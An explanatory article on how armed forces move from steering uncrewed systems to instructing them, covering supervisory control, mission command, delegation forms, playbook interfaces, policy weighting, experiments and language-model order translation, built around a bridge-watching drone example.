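# Instructing autonomous military systems instead of operating them

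## From steering a machine to giving it a task

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles, vessels and computer programs that carry out at least part of a military task without a person controlling every step. For most of the history of uncrewed machines, an operator steered them from a distance. Armed forces now increasingly give a machine, or a group of machines, a task and some limits, and let the software work out the movements. The operator has to compose an instruction instead of handling a control stick, and has to decide, as officers once did only with human subordinates, how much to spell out, how much to leave open and what to expect back.

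Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study for the Australian Army, places it on a spectrum according to how much human direction or supervision a system needs to work effectively.

### One bridge, four orders

Suppose that an infantry company holds one bank of a river, and its commander wants to know whether enemy armour, meaning tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles, comes over a bridge during the night. The company has a small uncrewed aircraft with a thermal camera, and a soldier who can use it in four ways. (To say that the aircraft "decides" something is shorthand: its software selects one option over others, by fixed rules or by a trained model.)

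The soldier can steer the aircraft, choosing its heading, height and speed from moment to moment. She also points the camera and judges whether the warm shape on the approach road is a tank or a lorry, so nobody is watching the bridge when she looks away. The flight computer only sets the speed of each motor to keep the aircraft level and moving where she steers it.

Or she can set waypoints, a series of positions on a digital map, each with a height and perhaps a camera angle. She plans the whole route in advance and still interprets the pictures herself, while the software controls how the aircraft flies between points, including how far it leans into the wind and when it begins a turn. The software has no information about the purpose of the route, so if fog covers the river, the aircraft keeps flying the same circuit and filming.

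When she gives the task "watch this bridge", she names an object and an activity, and perhaps a minimum height. The machine now decides where to fly, which side to look from, when to descend below the cloud and, if the company owns a second aircraft, when to hand over before the battery runs out. She still receives the video and decides what in it matters.

The last order, "tell me if armour crosses before dawn", states a goal. The person giving it decides little more than what she wants to know and by when, leaving the machine to decide where to look, for how long, what counts as armour or as crossing, and how strong the evidence must be before it alerts anyone. It must decide, for example, whether to count a tank on the back of a transporter, or two tanks that reach the middle of the bridge and turn round. No alert by morning may mean that no armour came, or that the camera missed it.

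A waypoint plan can run to dozens of numbers, and this order has seven words. The shorter order leaves far more to interpretation.

### Direct control, supervisory control and levels of automation

Under direct control, a person continuously steers the machine or commands each movement. Under supervisory control, a person sets tasks and monitors the machine while it carries out the control. The distinction comes from work on remote manipulators. In the 1940s Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, built mechanical arms that copied the movements of an operator's hand, a form of direct control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues later put a computer between the hand and the arm. Brooks and Sheridan described one such system, SUPERMAN, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*.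 The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and supervised the machine as it performed the well-defined subtasks. The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with a human supervisor who directs and monitors a human subordinate.

Waypoint flight falls between steering a machine and giving it a task, because the soldier still sets every leg of the route but the machine does the flying. Delegation begins with an order like "watch this bridge". It means giving a machine or a person a task along with some authority to decide how to do it.

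Engineers have tried to grade the steps more finely. The best-known scale has ten levels of automation and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. At the levels just above, the computer lists options, and then recommends one. Halfway up, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at the next level it announces the choice in time for the person to stop it. At higher levels, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, in some cases only on request. At the highest level, the computer determines whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone.

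The scale helps establish who chooses and who approves, but it is less useful for describing an instruction. The same aircraft can rate near the top for flying and near the bottom for identifying vehicles, so a single number for the whole machine hides the difference that matters to its user. An aircraft could also carry out both "watch this bridge" and "tell me if armour crosses before dawn" without asking for approval. Both orders would then get the same grade for autonomy in flight, although the second requires the machine to interpret much more of what the commander wants.

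### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses coarser terms. A human is "in the loop" when the machine needs a person's approval before it takes a significant action, "on the loop" when the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when the machine acts without approval or supervision. These phrases are ambiguous because speakers seldom specify which loop they mean.

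Whether a human is in the loop depends on which decisions the loop includes, even when the hardware is the same. A 2024 essay in Providence, an American magazine, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, a missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the best course for an intercept. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire, but not if it includes only that calculation. The same applies at the bridge. If the company's mortars fire only after the commander has read the aircraft's report, he is in the loop for firing but not for deciding whether the vehicle was a tank, which may well determine whether he fires.

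American policy does not always keep a human in the loop, though according to the Providence essay, officials often reassure audiences that it will. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", though it does name the senior officials who must review such a weapon before development and again before fielding. The only firm promise of a human in the loop is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and it covers only nuclear weapons. The essay also objects that the phrase "human in the loop" gets the priorities wrong, because it starts with the machine's process and fits the person in afterward.

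Even where everyone agrees on a person's place in the loop, approval may come at the wrong moment. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University describe this problem in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense. If a person approves only the final strike, software may already have narrowed the choice by positioning the forces and ranking the targets. If a person approves every intermediate step, the force loses the speed it bought the software for. Annett and Giordano propose translating the commander's wishes into constraints and weights before the operation begins, so that these limit every automated choice. They offer a mathematical sketch and report no trial of it, but much of the field has also moved away from approving actions one at a time and towards giving better instructions at the start.

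### Why armed forces are moving towards instruction

Part of the reason is that direct control needs at least one operator for every machine, so a unit with forty drones and six operators can fly only six drones at a time. *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) is a UK Ministry of Defence paper on how British forces should use robots and artificial intelligence up to 2035. The first great advantage it lists is mass that grows "increasingly independent of the numbers and locations of human combatants". *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (2024), written by Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues for a British and an American research institute, discusses span of control, the number of subordinates that one commander can direct. They expect automation to ease that limit considerably and let smaller staffs control more equipment. They also warn that fewer operators need not mean a smaller army, because somebody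 has to repair and supply the machines. In the United States, the pilot of an F-22 fighter has already directed an uncrewed jet in a flight test, and the Pentagon has held a competition for an orchestrator, software that turns one person's order into coordinated tasks for several different machines.

Radio links are another reason. Steering from a distance requires a steady flow of pictures in one direction and commands in the other, and an enemy can jam both, as Russian and Ukrainian forces have done to each other's drones. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a trade-off in which a machine that can do more by itself needs less remote control, uses less bandwidth, and works better when others contest or crowd the radio spectrum. In the bridge example, a soldier who steers the aircraft loses the use of it within seconds of losing the link. With a goal-level order, she needs the link twice,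 to send the order and to receive the warning, but the aircraft's observation is useless to her if the warning cannot get through.

Some events also move too fast for a person to steer a machine through them. Missile defence is the established case, and Kaushal and colleagues cite it as a field where automation already eases the commander's load. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) extends the argument to groups of robots that coordinate with one another at machine speed. To improve on what such a group is doing, an officer on the spot would have to process information faster than the machines and correct them without upsetting their coordination. Hill and Niemi, one then at the US Army War College and the other a recent graduate of it, think this very unlikely. They conclude that automation at the lowest levels will move meaningful control up the hierarchy, from the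 lieutenant who would once have fought the battle to the colonel who sets the goal. This runs against the usual talk of pushing decisions downwards.

Speed is the least general of these reasons. Hill and Niemi themselves accuse military writers of making a fetish of fast decisions, and cite the Roman general Fabius, who saved Rome from Hannibal by prolonging the war. When an aircraft watches a bridge all night, nothing happens too fast for a human to follow. The reasons to instruct the aircraft in that case are the link and the soldier's attention, which the company needs elsewhere.

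### Mission command and commander's intent

Armies had to give orders to people they could not supervise directly long before they had machines to instruct. Their most developed method is mission command, in which commanders state what is to be achieved and subordinates decide how. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) describes it as the Army's approach to command and control, one that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution" to the degree that suits the situation. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sums it up as "centralised intent and decentralised execution".

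The method goes back to Prussia's reforms after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers came to see that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, promoted the method as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

Commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, is the part of the order that makes this possible. It is meant to guide action when the plan fails. The US Army expects soldiers two levels down to remember it, and considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long. The commander may add key tasks, such as ground that the force must control, and give the purpose of each so that subordinates can tell what still matters when the original plan no longer fits.

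Its manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's army and then get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging its resources for war. Grant left the method to Sherman and asked only to see his plan. Sherman answered within the week, restated the aim, and undertook to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, a task he inferred from Grant's wish to work all parts of the army together. An aircraft at the bridge would need to make the same kind of inference if enemy engineers began to lay a pontoon bridge a kilometre upstream. The order mentions only crossing, and nothing has crossed yet, but a sentry who knew that the commander feared a surprise attack on his flank would report the work at once.

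Under mission command, the US Army tells commanders to tighten or loosen control depending on the situation. In an air assault, for example, the flight and landing need exact timing and therefore tighter control than the ground fighting that follows. Mission command also requires competent subordinates who share the commander's understanding, and commanders can delegate authority to them but never responsibility. The term has caused confusion because, as Hill and Niemi found in 2017, American doctrine used it both for a technique suited to units cut off from their headquarters and for an entire philosophy of command. Two years later the Army conceded that it had used the term for several things, and brought back "command and control" as the general term.

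### Human-machine teaming

Human-machine teaming is the usual official name for arrangements in which people and partly autonomous machines pursue a shared mission. The UK Ministry of Defence defines human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems". Read literally, this definition is broad enough to include a gun crew and its gun. The ministry admits that writers on the subject use many terms interchangeably or in different senses, and that drawing sharp boundaries between these terms can be impossible.

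Other definitions of human-machine teaming differ. For Kaushal and colleagues, teaming requires a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. The operator's rules limit what a drone does, and the drone's own classification of targets changes what the operator does next. Artillery does not qualify, because a gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that its crew must take into account. Nor does full autonomy, because the person has no role after design and launch. They also separate teaming, which concerns tasks in physical space, from human-machine collaboration, which concerns thinking and deciding. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) does not make this distinction. It counts the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a crewed one and takes its tasks from the pilot, but argues that the Pentagon should also include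 software without a body, such as Project Maven, which picks out objects of interest in surveillance imagery. An analyst using Maven is therefore part of a human-machine team under the Atlantic Council's definition, whereas Kaushal and colleagues would class the work as collaboration.

Neads and colleagues also use the word "team" to make a prediction. They expect autonomous systems to become as integral to military operations as the soldiers beside them, and in that functional sense to change from tools into team members. The British definition does not require this change, because a component of a war-fighting system can be well integrated and remain a tool.

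## What an instruction to a machine contains

The order "tell me if armour crosses before dawn" contains a goal, a deadline and little else. In practice the company commander would add to it. He might want the aircraft kept away from the village, or the newer of the two aircraft used, or he might rather lose sight of the bridge for ten minutes than lose the aircraft. Each of these additions places a different kind of obligation on whoever receives it.

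### Five forms of delegation

Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, sorted such instructions into five forms. Miller worked at Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company in Minnesota, and wrote for engineers who wanted one busy person to control several uncrewed vehicles. He took the forms from the way people delegate to one another, and gave each a matching duty for the subordinate. Applied to the bridge, they look like this:

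| Form | Example | Duty of the subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: a state of the world to bring about | "I want to know by dawn whether armour has crossed" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| Plan: a series of actions | "Take off at ten, circle the bridge until five, come back" | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Constraint: something to avoid | "Do not fly over the village" | Avoid it if possible, and report if not |
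| Stipulation: something the plan must include | "Use the newer aircraft" | Include it if possible, and report if not |
| Policy: priorities for comparing outcomes | "An unbroken view matters more than staying unseen" | Choose whatever scores best under the priorities |

Goals and plans fail in different ways. In fog, an aircraft given a plan will probably keep circling, like the one flying waypoints, because it can still carry out every action on its list. An aircraft given a goal should drop below the fog or try another angle, and if nothing works, tell the company that nobody is watching the bridge. A commander who gives a plan therefore still has to notice when it stops serving its purpose.

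The duty attached to constraints is incomplete. Suppose the wind leaves only one route to the bridge, straight over the village. Miller's rule requires the aircraft to report this, but leaves open whether it should then wait for an answer or fly the route anyway. Someone has to decide that beforehand, particularly if an enemy may be jamming the link. Miller does allow a supervisor to require that a subordinate check in before it takes certain actions or uses certain resources, but each required check adds back some of the work that delegation was supposed to save.

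Most orders combine several forms of instruction. Grant's orders to Sherman gave a goal (break up Johnston's army) and hardly any plan, while an air assault order is mostly plan and stipulation. Miller wanted a machine to accept the same range of orders, so that an operator who had time to spare or doubted the machine could give more detail.

### Calling "Airfield Denial"

Most work on this idea uses plays, which are named, prepared task templates that an operator can call and adjust. The term comes from team sports, in which a captain calls out the name of a move and players who have practised it work out the running and passing themselves. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) applied plays to uncrewed combat aircraft. They wrote that each uncrewed aircraft over Afghanistan at the time reportedly needed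 four or five people to control it in flight.

Their prototype plans missions before take-off. Its opening screen offers three plays: interdiction, suppression of enemy air defences, and "Airfield Denial", a mission to stop the enemy from using an airfield. Suppose the operator picks Airfield Denial. The software already holds a general description of such a mission, which has an approach, an attack and a return, and may include an attack on the air defences before or during the main one.

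The operator must now supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. These are stipulations in Miller's sense, because any plan the software produces has to include them. The operator marks them on a terrain map, and can also pick the aircraft or leave that choice to the software. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", a planner fills in the rest. As few as five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft.

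The planner can do this because it uses a hierarchical task network, a tree in which each large task breaks down into smaller ones. In Miller and colleagues' example, a ground attack must contain an approach, an attack on the target and a return. It may also contain the suppression of air defences, for which the planner can choose artillery support, a decoy or a secondary attack. The approach itself breaks down into taking off, perhaps assembling, and then flying to the objective. The planner works down the tree, choosing among the alternatives at each fork, until it reaches tasks that the aircraft's control software can execute directly.

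Each choice in a plan uses up resources. An aircraft that flies as a decoy is not available for the attack, and a longer route leaves less fuel for the return. The planner tracks these limits as the plan grows and removes options that earlier choices have ruled out, so an operator still filling in details can see infeasible tasks greyed out on the menu. If the planner finds a complete set of choices within the limits, it returns a plan that keeps everything the operator specified. Otherwise, it reports the reason, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

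An operator who wants more control can open the approach task and choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, or set a height for take-off. More detail is useful only up to a point. Miller and colleagues imagine a complete plan that specifies a flap setting of 3.17 degrees for 27.16 seconds after 13:42. Nobody can know in advance that the aircraft will need that setting then, so the plan would be out of date before take-off. They suggest that the right level of detail also varies with rank. A lieutenant colonel with many aircraft might work only near the top of the tree, while a captain would want to check the lower branches.

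The operator must supply some items even though the software could supply them. Miller and colleagues, for example, require a person to name the target, although planning software could rank the airfields within range and pick one. Choosing which items to require is therefore partly a decision about authority, which designers make when they build the template, long before any operator calls the play.

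A two-word order is sufficient because the operator and the planner use the same tree, which the designers call a shared task model. When a squadron commander announces a ground attack, the pilots know roughly what they will be doing and what they still need to ask. The tree gives the software a limited version of that knowledge. Miller gives the example of an aircraft that is already circling when the operator calls "Airfield Denial". Any pilot would skip the take-off, but the software has to be built to recognise that this step is complete. Miller listed this among the problems still to solve for calling plays in flight. Human pilots also bring many unstated assumptions to a briefing, and no tree contains them. The planner can check a plan only against the information it has, so a plan that passes may still be infeasible.

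The prototype handled plans and stipulations but not goals or constraints. "Airfield Denial" was a plan, although the name sounds like a goal. It specified a mission to fly, and the aircraft could fly it faultlessly without putting the airfield out of use. Miller thought that accepting a goal such as "this airfield is destroyed" would require only a slight change to the task model, and changes to the planner and the screen.

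In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte define a task as an action, a target, success criteria and constraints. They work at the Bundeswehr University in Munich on fighter pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpit. The target is always a point, a moving point, a line or an area. Some actions imply their own success criteria, but the pilot must supply them for others, such as "watch the bridge" or any order that leaves open what counts as "crossing". Dudek and Schulte also propose that the software check each task as the pilot enters it and offer alternatives when it is infeasible. If a task can't be done by 0410, for example, an offer to do it by 0425 is more useful to a pilot under time pressure than a refusal.

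### Policy as arithmetic

Miller's fifth form is for commanders who have no single outcome in mind, or who must give instructions long before anyone knows what the situation will be. The commander assigns values to different kinds of outcome in advance, and the software adds up the values of the outcomes that each available option would produce.

Take a group of uncrewed aircraft on a reconnaissance mission. The commander gives +5 for arriving on time, +3 for staying undetected and −4 for each aircraft lost. The planner finds two feasible plans:

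| | On time | Undetected | Aircraft lost | Score with "undetected" at +3 | Score with "undetected" at +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | no | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan B | yes | yes | 1 | 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 | 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 |

The planner chooses A with the first set of values and B with the second, although the aircraft, the enemy and the two plans are the same in both cases. Both plans arrive on time, so the choice depends only on whether staying undetected is worth more than an aircraft. The choice switches when the value of staying undetected reaches 4. A commander who raised that value from 3 to 6 because stealth seemed to deserve more emphasis has also, perhaps without noticing, told the planner to sacrifice an aircraft for it.

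The numbers therefore express how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another, and multiplying all of them by ten would change nothing. Setting them by asking about trades ("how many aircraft would I give up to stay unseen?") is safer than rating the importance of each outcome separately. It also helps to test the policy on a few invented plans first and check whether the highest-scoring ones are those the commander would have picked.

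Risk makes the trades harder to see from the values alone. Suppose that plan B loses an aircraft with probability *p* instead of with certainty. If the planner compares average scores, then under the original values B earns 8 − 4*p* and A still earns 5, so B wins whenever *p* is below three quarters. The commander who wrote +3 and −4 would have accepted a 70 percent chance of losing an aircraft in return for staying undetected.

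A policy also gives a value of zero to everything it leaves out. If nobody has scored flights over the village, the planner will route aircraft over it for the smallest gain in punctuality. A large penalty makes such flights rare, but large enough gains elsewhere can still outweigh it. A commander who wants no flights over the village should make that a constraint.

The machine must also report when it cannot respect a constraint. Miller attaches no such duty to policies, presumably because one option always scores highest, even if all of them are terrible. A planner given only a policy will choose the least bad option and proceed. With a minimum score, it would have to stop and ask when every option fell below that score.

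Miller illustrates policy with a system his team built to let commanders decide in advance which requests for data should get scarce radio bandwidth. A general rule might give any request for weather information an importance of 0.2. A more specific rule might give 0.8 to weather requests that come from a particular reconnaissance task and draw on a particular satellite. The software checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches, so the specific rule must come first. Otherwise, the reconnaissance unit's request would match the general rule and get 0.2.

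The system also combined the policies of commanders who disagreed. In one illustration, a request scores 0.9 under the policy of the commander directly responsible. His superior's policy gives it 0.5 and overrides the first score. The policy of the commander above them both gives it 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5, which makes 0.6. Each commander chooses how his own policy combines with those beneath it. The unit that sent the request might never learn why the request waited behind other traffic when its own commander's policy rated it 0.9.

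### Weapons control statuses

Air defence units used graded instructions long before anyone wrote software for them. A gun or missile crew may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft, too little time to ask headquarters, so commanders set a weapons control status in advance. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly.

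Tight and free differ only in what happens to aircraft the crew cannot identify. The commander chooses whether to risk letting an enemy through or shooting down a friend, and the choice depends on facts the crew may not have, such as how many friendly aircraft are due back that evening. In Miller's terms, the status is a constraint on the crew's other orders. It doesn't change where the crew is or what place it protects, and the commander can tighten or relax it over the radio in a word or two.

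Orders like "weapons tight" can be short because crews are trained separately in what counts as positive identification, from radio transponder replies to agreed flight corridors. Software needs the same criteria as explicit tests and thresholds, and "weapons tight" will mean something different on two machines whose thresholds differ. "Self-defence" is also harder to define for a machine. A crew under "weapons hold" may shoot to save their own lives, but it is far from obvious that an unattended launcher should be allowed to shoot to save itself.

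### Formal order languages

A playbook works between one operator and the machines that hold its task model. A brigade that buys from a dozen manufacturers needs a vocabulary that all its equipment can read. C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published in 2020, provides one. The name refers to data exchange between command and control systems and simulations, but robots can also receive the messages. An order in this family of languages states who is to do what, where, when and why, with each part in a defined field and terms from an agreed list. A headquarters computer can then send a reconnaissance task to another country's simulation without anybody retyping it.

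Such a format makes clear where in the order to find the target and the deadline. It does much less to settle the meaning of a word like "screen" or "secure". Two manufacturers may both conform to the standard and still build systems that respond to the same word quite differently.

A subordinate needs to know the purpose of an operation, the rules for using force and how much authority he has been given. Military orders almost always convey these separately, which McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, consider a common cause of failures of control. They propose a language, RECITAL, that would hold all three together. The letters stand for rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfer of authority.

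McDermott and Folds's main example is a search for sea mines. The drone assigned to the USS Coronado fails, and the ship's crew takes over an experimental one from the USS San Diego. The new drone can neutralise mines as well as find them, and the Coronado's operators do not know it well. They must work out when they gain control of it and when they must return it, which rules now apply to destroying a mine, and whether the original plan still makes sense with a different machine. McDermott and Folds want the operators to have enough of this information in one place to decide for themselves. Their interface would present it at six levels of detail, from a summary of about ten seconds to full mission logs.

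RECITAL remains a concept with a prototype interface. Its designers wrote in 2022 that software could not yet handle orders in unstructured text, which is how people receive most intent and rules. Language models have since weakened that reason for using a formal language, but a defined field is still easier to check than a sentence.

### What plays achieved in experiments

In the earliest substantial test, people played capture-the-flag in an environment called RoboFlag, with up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005, *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*). Depending on the experiment, participants could call plays, set waypoints for the robots, or do both.

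In the first of three experiments, people could not predict whether their opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface made missions shorter and more likely to succeed. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether it could go to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

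A plausible explanation is that choosing how to give an order also takes attention, and that people with eight robots had none left for it. In a later field exercise one person directed about a hundred robots, so eight is not a general limit. Still, the eight-robot result is evidence against the assumption that more options always help.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays on a task closer to military work. Six pairs of young men, all regular video game players without military experience, shared three or five simulated aircraft. They had to find and strike high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer text messages. They worked in three ways: manually, with tools that helped them manage the cameras, and with three plays. One play watched chosen points, and another patrolled a route. The third prepared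 a strike by locking the cameras onto the target and putting a laser and a weapon on standby, but the participant still had to fire.

The participants also had a policy, a score sheet that stayed in view. A correct strike earned 50 points and a strike on the wrong vehicle lost 100. A person who cared only about points should have fired when more than two-thirds sure, because the expected gain and loss are equal at two-thirds. Tracking a target earned 20 points, and marking a civilian vehicle earned 5.

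Participants reached 66 percent of the possible score with plays, 62 percent by hand and 48 percent with the camera tools. The difference between plays and manual control was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that plays improved the total score. Plays did speed up strikes in the urban area, which took about 33 seconds instead of 65 by hand, but the scoring did not count the time saved. Plays also helped participants mark civilian vehicles correctly, with 66 percent marked correctly against 58 percent by hand. But participants answered 55 percent of the text messages with plays and 64 percent without. Fern and colleagues suspect that both the plays and the camera tools narrowed people's attention.

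The US Air Force Research Laboratory took plays further in a control station called IMPACT, which lets one operator defend a military base using uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of an operator calling for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends a vehicle, taking account of travel time and fuel. Another calculates a route that avoids no-fly zones. A third tracks progress and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports an evaluation in which the system helped operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

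Frost and colleagues tested a task-tracking display with 24 participants, half working with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. Participants rated the display well, averaging between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, but these ratings don't show how plays compare with manual control. Their complaints are more informative. They wanted a clearer link between each task and the plays they had called to deal with it. An operator with several plays running can forget why she called one of them, and then cannot tell whether it still serves a purpose. The redesigned display gives a task and all its plays the same colour.

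### When no play fits

Plays helped most when they had been prepared for the task at hand. Fern and colleagues link their results directly to this, because all three of their plays matched tasks the participants had to perform. They warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit an operation whose tasks change often, and that operators then need an easy way to modify the plays.

Suppose the enemy engineers start on their pontoon bridge upstream, and the soldier's playbook has only two plays, "watch a point" and "patrol a route". She can call the patrol play along the riverbank, which will point the camera at the right stretch of water. But if the play alerts her only to vehicles, it won't report men or boats, and she may take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is there. If the software allows it and she has time, she can build a better instruction from smaller tasks. She could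 also define a new play, which the early Playbook allowed in principle but had not yet implemented. A free-language order would let her name the pontoon bridge, but the machine might misinterpret her.

Otherwise she has to set waypoints or take over the controls and watch the pictures herself. That works with one aircraft, as long as the link holds and she has kept in practice. With a dozen, she would have to leave the others running plays she had called before the engineers arrived.

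## Spoken and written orders interpreted by language models

When the soldier's playbook has no play for a pontoon bridge, she could say what she wants watched, provided software can turn her sentence into tasks for the aircraft. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, have made this plausible, and the Pentagon is offering companies prize money to build such software.

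### The orchestrator competition

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, joined the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in opening a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that takes orders by voice, text and touch and does not depend on one type of vehicle. General Frank Donovan, who leads the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. His list resembles Miller's five forms of delegation, except that the speaker would no longer have to sort an order into them.

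The Navy's earlier swarm trials were simpler. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes one in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another in which the manoeuvres were choreographed. The new guidance for competitors calls for more, judging by two sample orders in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation, which leaves little to interpret. The other tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow it, the software needs the location of Line Bravo and a definition of a threat. The order also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do once a threat has crossed.

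DIU planned about six months of increasingly difficult tests. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases, which begin with software development and later include finding and engaging targets. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI entered and are reportedly working together on the whole project. Google's submission was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models.

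OpenAI had a narrower role, as a partner of two companies that the Pentagon had selected. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have any authority over targets. The Decoder reports that several defence officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translating commands.

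A language model that is only meant to translate orders, with no formal authority over targets, could still determine whether force is used. To translate "stop anything coming over the bridge", it has to choose an instruction for "stop", and the available ones might include blocking the road, sending a warning and opening fire. If a person or a separate program makes that choice instead, the model is only translating.

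On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. It named no winners but promised to publish the results when the competition ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) describes a later memo that sets dates for a new drone command, but she lists no milestones for the orchestrator. For now, the detailed evidence comes from civilian research.

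### From a spoken order to a flight

Suppose the soldier says, "Watch the bridge until dawn, keep away from the village, and tell me if armour crosses." A cautious design would process her order in eight steps, starting by converting her speech to text. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) compared two programs that turn spoken commands in nine European languages into English text. On average, one took about 4.0 seconds per command and the other 5.2.

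A language model then separates the task from its constraints. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who announces a new task in room B and adds "avoid the bushes near the door". The paper's model picks out the task and the constraint and sends each to the part of the software that handles it. A model given the bridge order should extract an action, a target, an end time, an area to avoid and a condition for raising the alarm.

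Some of those items are incomplete, so the third step is to ask about them. If the map shows a road bridge and a railway bridge, the software should ask which one she means. It might also ask what counts as armour, or what to do if the only open route crosses the village. Each question takes up the soldier's time, so the software should ask only if different answers would lead to different plans and no standing order settles the matter. Majeed and Majid's design has no such step and either produces a plan or returns an error. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), the model fills the gaps itself. Given the request "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire", it chooses the houses from an aerial map.

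Next, the software writes a plan with a defined place for each item. The language model can write the whole plan, or it can fill in only the task and limits and leave routes and timings to a conventional planner, like the one used in "Airfield Denial". Li and colleagues chose the second approach, arguing that models which do the planning themselves often reason poorly about the physical space and produce plans that robots cannot carry out consistently.

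Ordinary code can then check the plan against fixed rules. It can calculate whether the route stays clear of the village and whether the battery will last until dawn, and look up whether this aircraft can perform "watch". As with the Playbook, the code should return a plan that fails these checks with the reason, so the soldier can relax a limit if she chooses.

The sixth step is read-back. On the radio, soldiers repeat an order so that whoever gave it can catch a mistake. Software can do this too, but a reply of "watching bridge, avoiding village, will report armour" would only confirm that it had recognised the soldier's words. A read-back built from the plan might state that aircraft two will watch the road bridge until 05:40, stay 500 metres from the village, and report tracked vehicles that reach the near bank. The soldier could then notice that the plan leaves out wheeled armoured vehicles.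 A fixed template is safer than a language model, which might turn "tracked vehicles" back into "armour" and hide the error.

The operator approves, corrects or rejects the language model's plan. Sautenkov and colleagues' software shows the waypoints on a map before it dispatches the drones. In a trial with real robots, Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave operators about three candidate plans per task (*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, 2026).

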